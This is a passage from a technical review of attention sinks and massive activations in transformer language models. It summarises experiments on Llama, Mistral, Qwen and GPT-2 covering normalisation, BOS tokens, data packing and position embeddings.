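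Mao and colleagues also fed the feed-forward block random vectors in which they had moved the largest value to coordinate 894, and the output contained massive activations. When they moved the largest value to coordinate 0 or 1742 instead, the output contained none. The block therefore responds to coordinate 894 whatever the rest of the vector contains.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the normalisation just before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, these activations appear in layer 7, where the normalisation multiplies some coordinates by large learned gains. The first token's vector is concentrated in those coordinates, so its normalised vector is much longer than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further. They consider the feed-forward block the main cause and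 the normalisation a control on its scale. The growth does not always happen in a single layer. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two feed-forward blocks for Qwen2.5-7B, in layers 4 and 5.

### From a large vector to a short key

A pre-norm model normalises the residual stream before each attention block, which makes the first token's vector nearly the same in every text.

In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507. If the other 4,094 coordinates have a root mean square of 0.4, the root mean square of the whole vector is 46.4. Without the learned gain, RMSNorm turns the two large values into 55.1 and −32.5 and shrinks a coordinate of 0.4 to 0.009. At an ordinary token, the same coordinate would become 1. Normalisation therefore removes almost all the differences between first words.

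This would still work if the massive activations were smaller. If two different first words share the same two large values but are otherwise unrelated, their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The similarity would still be 0.993 if those values were ten times smaller, but it would fall to 0.57 if they were a hundred times smaller. Above a certain size, further growth hardly changes the input to the heads. This fits a comparison by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Their model trained without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights during training) had a larger maximum activation than the standard model, 12,275 compared with 3,818, but a lower sink rate, 34% compared with 46%.

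Each head computes the key as a linear function of this vector. Because only two coordinates matter, the first token's key in this example is approximately

$$k_1 \approx 55.1\,a - 32.5\,b$$

where a and b are the rows of the head's key matrix that belong to these coordinates. They are the same for every text, so each head has one fixed key for the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head, whereas the keys of ordinary tokens spread over many more.

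In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its residual vector is long. Normalisation removes the length of the residual vector, so the length of the key depends only on the rows a and b. For the key to be short, these rows must be short or nearly cancel each other. The value matrix has its own two rows for the same coordinates, so training can make the sink's value small, as a no-op requires, by adjusting just those rows.

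A short key can still attract attention because the score also depends on the angle between query and key:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos(q_i,k_j)$$

Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the product of the query and key lengths is comparatively small for the first token, but the cosine between query and key is much larger than for other tokens. A large cosine can make up for a short key. Suppose a query has length 20 in a head with 128 dimensions. The sink's key has length 5 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, while the other 63 keys each have length 15 and a cosine of 0.1. After division by √128, the sink scores 8.0 and the others 2.7 each, so the sink gets 76% of the attention. If the sink's cosine were also 0.1, it would score 0.9 and get almost no attention.

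The sink's score does not have to be high in absolute terms. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that after the massive activations appear, most scores between ordinary tokens are negative on average, while the tokens with massive activations get slightly positive scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so this gap is enough to make those tokens sinks.

A fixed key creates a sink only in heads whose queries point towards it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of two heads in two dimensions. In the sink head, the ordinary queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the other keys. In the other head, they were about equally far from both.

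### Switching them off in trained models

If massive activations produce the sink in this way, removing them from a trained model should also remove the sink. Mao and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-3.2-1B with ten sentences. They overwrote only coordinate 894 of the first token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 2, and measured the average attention to the first token in layer 3. The first token received 0.89 of the attention when the coordinate had its original value of about 8.8. When they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 0.46.

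How strong a sink 0.46 is depends on sentence length, since evenly spread attention would give 0.29 on ten tokens and 0.46 on five. The result also complicates the claim that this one coordinate controls the sink. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including the values around zero that ordinary tokens have. A high value is therefore not necessary, and the rest of the first token's vector must be enough to open the neuron. Mao and colleagues had to push the coordinate far below its natural range to stop it.

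Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, compared three models on eight 128-token texts that began with BOS. In each model, Li fixed the three largest coordinates at zero or at an ordinary value, at every layer and position.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers by which massive activations precede the sink | 2 | 1 | 0 |
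| Attention to BOS, before | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| Attention to BOS, after | 55% | 71% | 5% |
| Loss, before and after | 3.8 → 8.3 | 3.4 → 9.2 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Fixing three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. The massive activations never appeared later than the sink, but the sink disappeared without them only in Llama-3-8B. Li concludes that which one causes the other depends on the architecture. Llama models pass the sink through a few coordinates, and the other two models produce it in some other way. GPT-2 has another route through its learned position embedding.

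The intervention on Llama-3-8B appears to have damaged more than the sink, although Li calls its effect surgical because attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. The average entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a query spreads its attention, rose from 1.37 to 3.84. Perfectly even attention over texts of this length gives 3.88, so nearly all heads must have lost whatever pattern they had. Attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed because it was already close to the even level. The final loss of 14.1 is also worse than the 11.8 the model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The intervention shows that Llama's sink depends on these coordinates, but so does much of the rest of the model.

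Comparing these three models cannot establish what causes the contrast between them, because they differ in several ways. Pythia and GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling, whereas Llama uses RMSNorm. Pythia also applies rotary embedding to only part of each query and key, and Llama-3-8B is far larger than the other two.

Shi and colleagues used a milder intervention. Starting at the layer where massive activations appear, they hid some of the coordinates with the largest normalisation gains from the attention blocks. This weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Shi and colleagues argue that the sink's fixed direction makes attention less responsive to the text, so weakening it a little helps. The results also show that a model can tolerate some loss of the signal.

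### Training models without them

Intervening on a trained model cannot show whether another model could form sinks differently, because the trained model relies on the mechanism it has learned. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore also trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with a different normalisation or feed-forward block.

| Version | Largest activation | Sink rate | Perplexity |
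|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 45% | 9.8 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 153 | 61% | 10.0 |
| Feed-forward block without a gate (GELU) | 3,369 | 69% | 10.1 |
| Linear feed-forward block | 688 | 59% | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 74% | 10.8 |

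Normalising each block's output prevents any single block from adding values in the thousands to the stream. The largest activation fell sharply, but the sink rate hardly changed. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing by the length of the whole vector, so a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others, and sinks can no longer form through a nearly constant vector. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink and had the highest sink rate of the three models with altered normalisation, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify how the sink forms.

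They conclude that massive activations and sinks usually occur together because of pre-norm, and that neither is needed for good language modelling. The first of the three altered models is weak evidence for this, because an activation of 520 is still large. In the example above, values ten times smaller than Llama's are enough to make the first token's vector nearly constant. The other two models are more convincing. The last three rows show that the type of feed-forward block mostly affects how quickly the values grow. Without a nonlinear feed-forward block, the values build up over several layers and stay smaller.

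Gu and colleagues trained a small post-norm model, in which each layer normalises the residual stream after adding to it. Its sink rate was 13.5%, compared with 18.2% for the pre-norm version. The normalised stream contained no massive activations, but they still appeared inside each layer, just before the normalisation. This model may well rely on normalising a large value, as a pre-norm model does, only in a different place, so it is poor evidence that sinks can form without massive activations.

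Massive activations disappear when a model no longer has a reason to put the sink on a real token. Gu and colleagues trained models with an extra learned key in each head, which moved the sink away from the first token, and found no massive activations. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value, the sink moved back to the first token and the massive activations returned. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found no massive activations in a GPT-2 model that they trained with a learned key and value in each head. Models trained with a learned token at the start of the input still had them. Each head has to compute that token's key from the residual stream, whereas an extra learned key is a parameter of the head and doesn't depend on the stream.

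These experiments show that when a trained Llama model processes a text, the massive activations come first and the sink depends on them. During training, however, the starting point seems to be that heads need somewhere to put their attention, and massive activations are one way for a pre-norm model to provide it. Sigmoid attention, which doesn't need a sink, also produced no massive activations in Gu and colleagues' models, even with a billion parameters.

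Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, the largest activation was 1,205 and the sink rate was 11%. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report them in networks without attention, including an image classifier made of feed-forward layers with residual connections. They argue that a dominant coordinate keeps a network's internal values away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so small changes to the input are less likely to change the output. When they set the six largest activations of Pythia-160M to zero, the share of predictions that survived a deliberate input disturbance fell from 6.6% to 1.0%, compared with 6.1% when they zeroed six random activations. But zeroing the largest activations also halved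 accuracy, so part of the drop may reflect a damaged model.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) also disputes that massive activations are the main cause of sinks. It argues that the two work together to counter over-mixing, with sinks limiting the mixing among the other tokens.

### Growth during training

The link to attention cannot fully explain the size of massive activations, because a vector can be nearly constant without values in the thousands. One explanation comes from the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change during training. RMSNorm also divides the gradient that flows back through it by the vector's root mean square. In the LLaMA2-7B example, this would shrink the first token's gradient by a factor of about 46 and enlarge the gradient of a token with a root mean square of 0.4 by a factor of 2.5.

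This matters for a sink because the gradients from the many later tokens that attend to it add up there. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, describe a proposal by Chen and colleagues that a large vector protects the sink from this accumulated gradient. Chen and colleagues tested it by weakening the gradient that reaches the sink through the value vectors. The massive activations became smaller while the sinks remained. If this holds generally, sinks are part of the reason massive activations grow during training, which reverses the order of cause and effect when the model processes a text.

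McClendon and colleagues tested the relation in their own 51-million-parameter model by removing large coordinates one at a time. The product of the sink's gradient and its root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever coordinate they removed. The protection therefore depends on the size of the whole vector, to which the largest coordinate is only one of several contributors.

The proposal gives a minimum size but no maximum. McClendon and colleagues found that weight decay sets the upper limit. When they continued training from near the activations' peak, the typical activation size kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across different strengths of weight decay, the peak of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the strength, so a decay four times stronger would halve it. The much larger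 values that Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw without weight decay fit this account.

Which coordinates become massive depends largely on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in the random seed. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The first set, which Li fixed in the clamping experiment, became the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and stayed the largest until the end, while the gap to the other coordinates kept growing. Coordinate numbers such as 1415 in LLaMA2-7B are therefore probably specific to one training run.

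## Does the sink belong to a position or to a token?

The causal mask makes the first position different from all others, but many models' inputs also always start with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, so either could cause the sink. Full stops and newlines in the middle of a text can become sinks too. To separate the two causes, researchers have put ordinary words at the start, moved the BOS token elsewhere and changed the start of the training texts. Position alone is enough to produce a sink in the Llama models, while the sink in Mistral-7B depends almost entirely on the BOS token.

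### Deleting the first tokens from the cache

The question first came up in engineering work on saving memory during text generation. A language model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache so that it does not recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the text, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that models break down when the first tokens drop out of the cache. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

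To test whether the words themselves mattered, Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with newlines. Perplexity was 5.60, so they concluded that the tokens' position matters more than their meaning. But newlines are not a neutral replacement, because a newline in the middle of a text can also be a sink in Llama 2.

A slower method, which recomputes all keys and values from the most recent tokens at every step, gives better evidence for position. The oldest of these tokens is an arbitrary word from the middle of the book, but the model processes it as a first token, and perplexity is about as low as with the four original tokens. In the cache that failed, the model had computed the oldest token's key and value while other tokens still came before it. To act as a sink, a token therefore has to be first when the model computes its key and value, not just the oldest one left in the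 cache.

Xiao and colleagues also varied how many of the first tokens they kept, and the table shows the resulting perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books. The total cache size was 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the other models.

| Model | None kept | First token | First two | First four | First eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
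| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |

Only Llama-2-7B needs more than two initial tokens to fully restore performance, although "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" presents this as a general result. The other three models need just the first token. Falcon and Pythia also lose much less than the other two without it, so a model with a strong sink does not always collapse when the sink is removed.

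In *The Singular Anchor*, Khalil found that the first token gets far more attention than the next few in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models. That comparison cannot separate the effect of position from that of the token, because Llama and Mistral normally start every input with the same token, BOS.

Xiao and colleagues used their finding to develop StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens permanently and renumbers positions within the cache. The method kept models stable on texts of more than 4 million tokens. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, software libraries from Hugging Face and NVIDIA now include it.

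### Removing and moving the BOS token

Peng and colleagues measured sink rates without BOS of 89% for Llama-3.1-8B and 2% for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Such results show that Llama models can form a sink largely without BOS, but not whether BOS also attracts attention when it appears later in a passage. Kiya and colleagues tested this by swapping BOS with the token at position 16 in 64-token passages.

| Model | Position 1, BOS there | Position 1, BOS moved to 16 | Position 16, BOS there |
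|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

In the Llama models, when BOS is placed later in the sequence, both BOS and the ordinary word at the start become sinks. The word attracts attention because it is first, and BOS attracts attention wherever it is. Kiya and colleagues forced an ordinary token to attend only to itself. BOS at position 16 is a weaker sink than that token in Llama-3.2-3B (43% against 74%) but a much stronger one in Mistral (64% against 15%).

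The rates at position 1 probably overstate the first token's share of attention once both sinks are visible, because the first 15 queries cannot attend to BOS at position 16. If a head gives the first token 90% of its attention on those queries, they contribute 0.21 to its average over all 64. The head then passes the threshold of 0.3 if it gives the first token about 12% on average over the other 49 queries.

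Peng and colleagues also measured prediction loss with and without BOS on texts of up to 64 tokens. Removing BOS raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.66 to 2.79 but lowered Mistral's slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, even though Mistral lost nearly all its sinks. When they put eight copies of BOS at the start, Mistral's loss rose by 0.47, whereas eight copies of the first ordinary word raised it by only 0.05. They take this as evidence that a first token identified by position works better as a sink than the BOS embedding does. A simpler explanation is that a row of BOS tokens is unlike anything in the training data.

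### Sliding windows

Peng and colleagues trace Mistral's dependence on BOS to its sliding attention window, which hides the first token from later queries during training. They think such a model develops other ways of keeping heads inactive.

Hybrid models that mix windowed and full-attention layers provide some support for this account. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which only the full-attention layers had a sink on the first token. Gu and colleagues also found that a small window prevents the sink from emerging. With larger windows, however, their models still formed a sink without BOS, which Mistral does not. The published configuration of Mistral-7B-v0.3 also has no sliding window, so the account would require the behavior to have persisted from the first release, which did have one.

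### How developers pack the training data

The tokens at the first position during training may matter more than the window. Developers join documents into a long stream, mark the boundaries with a BOS or end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and cut the stream into chunks of equal length, so most chunks begin in the middle of a document. Xiao and colleagues point out that Llama 2's developers added BOS before cutting the stream, so the first token of a chunk was usually a random word.

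Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, using several versions of this procedure. Some versions used ordinary causal masking, which lets a token attend to earlier documents in its chunk, and others used intra-document masking, which limits it to its own document. In two versions they also fixed a BOS token at the start of every chunk and made it visible to all later tokens. They tested the models on 100 sequences of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

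| Masking | BOS in training | Input at test | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | none (EOS between documents) | boundary token + text | 65% | 2.69 |
| Causal | none (EOS between documents) | text | 65% | 2.70 |
| Causal | fixed at the start of each chunk | BOS + text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Causal | fixed at the start of each chunk | text | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Intra-document | none (EOS between documents) | text | 28% | 2.67 |
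| Intra-document | before each document | BOS + text | 83% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | before each document | text | 50% | 2.68 |
| Intra-document | fixed at the start of each chunk | BOS + text | 91% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | fixed at the start of each chunk | text | 0% | 7.78 |

A model trained with varying words at the first position learned to turn any of them into a sink, while a model always trained with BOS there had strong sinks with BOS and none without it. When BOS is missing, the first word's representation is still unmixed with those of other tokens, but training never required the model to respond to that state in ordinary words.

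In the versions with a fixed BOS, removing the token also ruined the model's predictions. Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a 160-million-parameter model that they trained with a learned sink token at the start of every text. Its perplexity was 18.01 with the token in the cache and 1,235 without it. The perplexity of an otherwise identical model trained without a sink token rose only from 18.05 with its first two tokens in the cache to 27.87 with neither.

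Mistral loses its sink, as the models with a fixed BOS do, but unlike theirs, its prediction loss hardly changes. A different training layout could explain the lost sink, but not why Mistral predicts text so well without one.

### Does a random first word suppress the sink?

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) argue in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that the sink belongs to the token. They replaced the BOS token of Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token and found that the first position then received almost no attention. This result conflicts with the tests above, which used other measures and inputs.

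| Study | Model | Input | Tokens | Measure | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruscio and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Wikipedia text, random uncommon first token | 256 | highest average attention of any head in a layer | below 0.05 |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | web text without BOS | up to 64 | share of heads above 0.3 | 79% |
| Kiya and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Wikipedia text without BOS | 64 | share of heads above 0.3 | 92% |
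| Gu and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | random tokens | 64 | share of heads above 0.3 | 91% |

The measure can't explain the gap, because Ruscio and colleagues report the head with the highest attention, and one strong sink head in the layer would be enough for a high value. The longer input can't explain it either. A first token that gets 30% of a query's attention alongside 63 equally weighted tokens would still get about 10% alongside 255, and most sink heads in Llama models start far above 30%.

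The input differs more. A rare token in front of a natural text is an unusual combination, whereas Peng and colleagues kept the passage's original first word. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that nearly every token in the vocabulary develops massive activations at the first position, so rarity alone is unlikely to eliminate the sink.

Gu and colleagues' test on random tokens is weaker evidence that the sink survives than the results of Peng and colleagues and of Kiya and colleagues, because a BOS token may have preceded the random tokens. Mistral-7B also scored 75% on those sequences, although it has almost no sinks without BOS in the other two studies.

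Ruscio and colleagues' other results also count against their conclusion. When they moved BOS to the ninth position in Llama-3.2-1B, its sink value was 0.92, but the ordinary token at the first position still had a value of 0.59. The first eight queries, which cannot attend to BOS, don't explain this, since they can add at most 0.03 to an average over 256 queries.

For Mistral with BOS in its normal place, they report only 0.27. That would mean no head in that layer reaches the usual threshold, but Kiya and colleagues found 98% of Mistral's heads above it. With a random first token, they report a value "below 0.40", which doesn't establish the supposed drop from 0.27. They don't say which layer these values come from. If it was one of the first two, where Llama's sink does depend on BOS, the values would fit Peng and colleagues' results.

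The evidence favours a first-position sink in Llama that survives without BOS. Ruscio and colleagues confirm that a sink follows BOS when it is moved, and they also found a sink value of 1.00 at the first position of Qwen-2.5-3B, which uses no BOS token. They treat the first-position sink as a fallback for texts with no special token to act as the sink, but the Llama results show that a first-position sink and a BOS sink can coexist.

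They also tested whether the identity of the first token affects what a sink passes on. In Qwen, they varied the first token over 300 prompts, kept the rest of the prompt identical, and recorded the output of several heads at position 65. For two heads in one early layer, the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of their output. Only the first token changed, so any variation had to come from it, directly or through the tokens in between. The test therefore shows that these heads' outputs are not exactly constant, but it does not show that the differences matter for the model's predictions.

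### Moving the sink through training

The sink does not always belong to the first position. Gu and colleagues moved it in several ways by changing the training data of small models, which they trained and tested without a BOS token.

| Change in training | Where the sink forms |
|---|---|
| None | first token (18%) |
| Random first token | first token (27%) |
| Random second token | first token (21%) |
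| Random first and second tokens | second token (14%), first token (2%) |
| The same fixed token always at position 2 or 3 | the fixed token |
| First five tokens attend to one another, loss starts after them | one of the five tokens |

A random first token makes a stronger sink than a natural one, perhaps because its content doesn't help prediction, so the model can overwrite it without harm. The sink tends to disappear when there are more random tokens at the start. A fixed token attracts the sink even when it is not first, presumably because its embedding is the same in every training text. The model can then learn one key and one value for it directly.

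The models with a five-token prefix are hard to explain with any theory based only on the causal mask. Each of the five tokens can attend to the other four, so none has to give all its attention to itself, yet one still becomes the sink and develops massive activations. An unmixed output is an easy way for a model to detect a starting point, but apparently not the only way. The five tokens still differ from later ones because they have no predictions to make.

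A fixed token becomes the sink only if it appears early enough. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed mask token at different positions. At position 2, the mask token became the sink instead of the first token, but at position 16 or later, the first token was the sink again.

The first position may remain the sink when the mask token is at position 16 because the 15 queries before the mask token cannot attend to it. Those queries need another sink, and once the model has learned to make one at the first position, later queries can use it too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that their models formed far fewer sinks when training ignored the predictions at early positions, which fits this explanation. The explanation has not been tested directly. It predicts that the mask token would become the sink at position 16 if the loss left out the queries before it.

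### Sinks in the middle of a text

Some tokens can become sinks at different positions. The clearest case in text-generating models is the EOS token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tested this by replacing one token of a text with EOS at different positions and finding the strongest sink each time. To compare early and late positions fairly, the test divided the total attention each token received by the number of queries that could attend to it.

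The strongest sink was at the first position when the input had no EOS token. When EOS was present, it was the strongest sink in 88% to 95% of evaluations for a standard model and 71% to 99% for a model with gated attention. The gates weakened attention to EOS by a factor of about three to five but rarely moved the sink. When EOS was far from the start, the first position was no longer the main sink.

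Packing may explain this. In training, EOS separates unrelated documents packed into one sequence, so it is effectively the start of the text for the tokens after it. The same token often serves as both BOS and EOS when a model generates text, and in those models an EOS in mid-text is the same token as the one at the start.

This reasoning does not extend to full stops and newlines, which also become sinks in some models. Guo and colleagues found that on ordinary prose, dormant heads in Llama 2-7B and OLMo tend to have sinks on the BOS token and the first delimiter, such as a full stop or semicolon. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a sink only on BOS. They suggest that the amount of code in the training data explains the difference. A sink should be a token that almost never matters, and punctuation carries little meaning in prose but a lot in code, where a misplaced semicolon changes the program.

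By their estimates, Llama 2 trained on at most 0.16 trillion tokens of code, OLMo's dataset contains about 0.41 trillion, and Llama 3.1 trained on about 2.6 trillion. The order fits, but the three models also differ in size, tokenizer and total training data, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. A direct test would be to train the same model with different shares of code.

The training method can also make punctuation the main sink. Transformer-XL, an older language model, reads text in blocks and lets each block attend to stored vectors from the one before. Fu and colleagues found its sinks on punctuation and other special tokens rather than on the first token, and they attribute this to the block scheme. Most blocks continue an earlier one, so the model rarely sees a token with nothing before it and may have too few examples to learn a sink at the first position.

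Outside text generation, the token can matter even more. BERT's sinks fall on separator tokens wherever they occur. In NLLB-200, a translation model, the sinks are punctuation marks and the language tag. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to their frequency in the training corpus. It concludes that vocabulary determines these sinks, so a researcher can filter them out by token without changing the model.

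It is less clear how delimiters acquire the vector of a sink than how the first token does. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that full stops and newlines often attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which would leave them nearly unmixed with other tokens, like a first token. Kiya and colleagues created sinks in mid-text by forcing this unmixed state, but they leave open whether it also explains the sinks that occur there naturally.

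Peng and colleagues describe sinks away from the start as generally harmful, citing studies in which reducing the attention on such tokens improved results. But a delimiter can receive a lot of attention without being a sink in the sense of a token with little information. *Think in Sentences* (2026) added a special marker at sentence boundaries during fine-tuning. On maths word problems, the final token of each sentence attended far more to this marker than to full stops or newlines. The paper interprets the marker as helping the model divide its reasoning into units. However, the marker would also receive high attention if heads attended to it only to do nothing. Measuring the marker's value vectors, or removing what heads read from it, would show which explanation is correct.

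## What does an absolute position embedding change?

An absolute position embedding makes the first position much easier for a model to recognise than an unmixed attention output or a BOS token does. The first layer receives e_i + p_i, the token's embedding plus its position vector. Since p_1 is the same in every text, the model can use it directly to form the sink. With fixed sinusoidal vectors, p_1 is hard to distinguish from p_2, because the two have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 at the usual settings. GPT-2 learns its position vectors, so training can make p_1 very different from the others.

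### Identical tokens in GPT-2 XL

In models without an absolute position embedding, a text of one repeated token produces no sink, because identical inputs stay identical in every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the inputs differ from the start, because position i receives the token embedding e plus a position embedding p_i. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 62% for this model on repeated-token texts, compared with 77% on natural text.

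They then changed the position vectors, replacing p_1 with the vector of a later position t in one test and swapping the two vectors in the other. The unmodified model had a sink rate of 62% in both tests, so they evidently used repeated tokens here too.

| Sink rate in GPT-2 XL | t = 5 | t = 10 | t = 15 | t = 20 | t = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, after replacing p_1 with p_t | 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 11% | 11% |
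| Position 1, after swapping p_1 and p_t | 1% | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Position t, after swapping p_1 and p_t | 58% | 54% | 53% | 52% | 51% |

The sink moves with p_1. After the swap, the fifth token is a sink in 58% of heads, although it can attend to four earlier tokens. The first token still attends only to itself, but it is a sink in only 11% of heads. Self-concentration alone is enough to create a sink in the Llama models, but it has little effect in GPT-2 XL. It may account for the remaining 11%, but it doesn't explain why this share grows with t.

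### The part of the score that all queries share

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how later layers use this vector in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, called a bias, to each query and key. The Llama models leave these biases out. If x_i is the vector that a head receives at position i, then

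$$q_i = x_iW_q + b_Q, \qquad k_j = x_jW_k + b_K$$

and the product of query and key has four terms:

$$q_i\cdot k_j = (x_iW_q)\cdot(x_jW_k) + (x_iW_q)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(x_jW_k) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The two terms that contain b_K do not depend on j. They raise or lower the scores of all tokens that a query can see by the same amount, so the softmax cancels them. The attention weights depend only on the match between the contents of the two tokens and on

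$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot(x_jW_k)$$

This term depends only on the token that receives the attention, so it raises or lowers token j's attention score by the same amount for every query. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed Δ for every head in layers 4 to 11 and found clearly higher values at the first position than at any other.

The attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 have 64 dimensions, so they divide each dot product by 8 before the softmax. To get 90% of the last token's attention in a 40-token text, the first token must score about 5.9 higher than each other token after this division. If the tokens' contents favour none of them, Δ_1 must therefore exceed the other shifts by about 47.

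The cancellation also explains a puzzling result in Dial (2025), *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, a post on the LessWrong forum about the same model. In head 0 of layer 7, the first token's score turned negative once Dial included the key bias, yet the token was still a sink. The key bias lowers every token's score by the same amount, so the first token keeps its lead.

### From a position vector to a few huge coordinates

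The shift Δ_j is also the dot product of the token's vector x_j and a fixed vector of 768 weights, one for each coordinate of the residual stream. The query bias and the key matrix determine these weights. A token gets a large shift if its vector has large entries, with the same sign as the weights, in the coordinates where the weights are large.

The first feed-forward block produces such a vector at position 1. To separate its effect on position from its effect on the word, Ran-Milo and colleagues passed the position vector through the block alone and defined the effective positional encoding as

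$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(p_i)$$

where MLP is the first feed-forward block. The block is nonlinear, so its response to e_i + p_i need not equal the sum of its responses to the two parts. They therefore compared EPE_i with the difference that adding p_i makes when the word is present. At position 1, the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.99, and the median was above 0.82 at every position. When they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median at position 1 fell to 0.76, so the approximation is good but not exact.

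Most coordinates of EPE_1 are near zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These are GPT-2's massive activations, and here they come from the position vector.

The heads have adapted to these three coordinates. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the weights in the shift are systematically larger at these coordinates than elsewhere. They also multiplied each position's EPE by the key matrix and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the query bias. It was strongly positive for the first position and mostly negative for the others, so the query bias raises the first position's attention score and lowers the scores of most others.

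In Dial's measurements, coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first token, and the normalisation before the attention block divides it by roughly 100. If it arrives as 30 and a head's weight for this coordinate is 1.6 (an invented number), the first token's shift is 48, while a token with a value of 1 in the same coordinate gets 1.6. If nothing else differs, this lead gives the first token almost 90% of the last query's attention in a text of 40 tokens.

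Dial also raised coordinate 447 slightly after the normalisation, on one short prompt. In layers 4 to 11, this increased attention to the first token for 99.9% of pairs of head and query position. Lowering the coordinate had the opposite effect.

The two accounts place the growth of this coordinate in different layers. Dial attributes it to the feed-forward block of "layer 2", which would be the third layer if the count starts at zero. Ran-Milo and colleagues focus on the first layer and report that later blocks act on the position vector in a similar but weaker way. Both could be right if the first block creates the pattern and a later one adds most of the absolute size.

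### Ten interventions

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed parts of the model while it processed text. They used 300 inputs, 100 each from film reviews, maths word problems and programming tasks, and cut each to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that tokens 21 to 40 give to the first token, over all heads in layers 4 to 11. They left out the first three layers and the last, where sinks are weaker, so the values are higher than a whole-model average.

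| Intervention | Attention to the first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the EPE directions of positions 1 and 2 after the first feed-forward block | 0.035 | 6% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 18% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 45% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50% |
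| Zero the key weights for the three huge coordinates | 0.367 | 65% |
| *Control:* zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |
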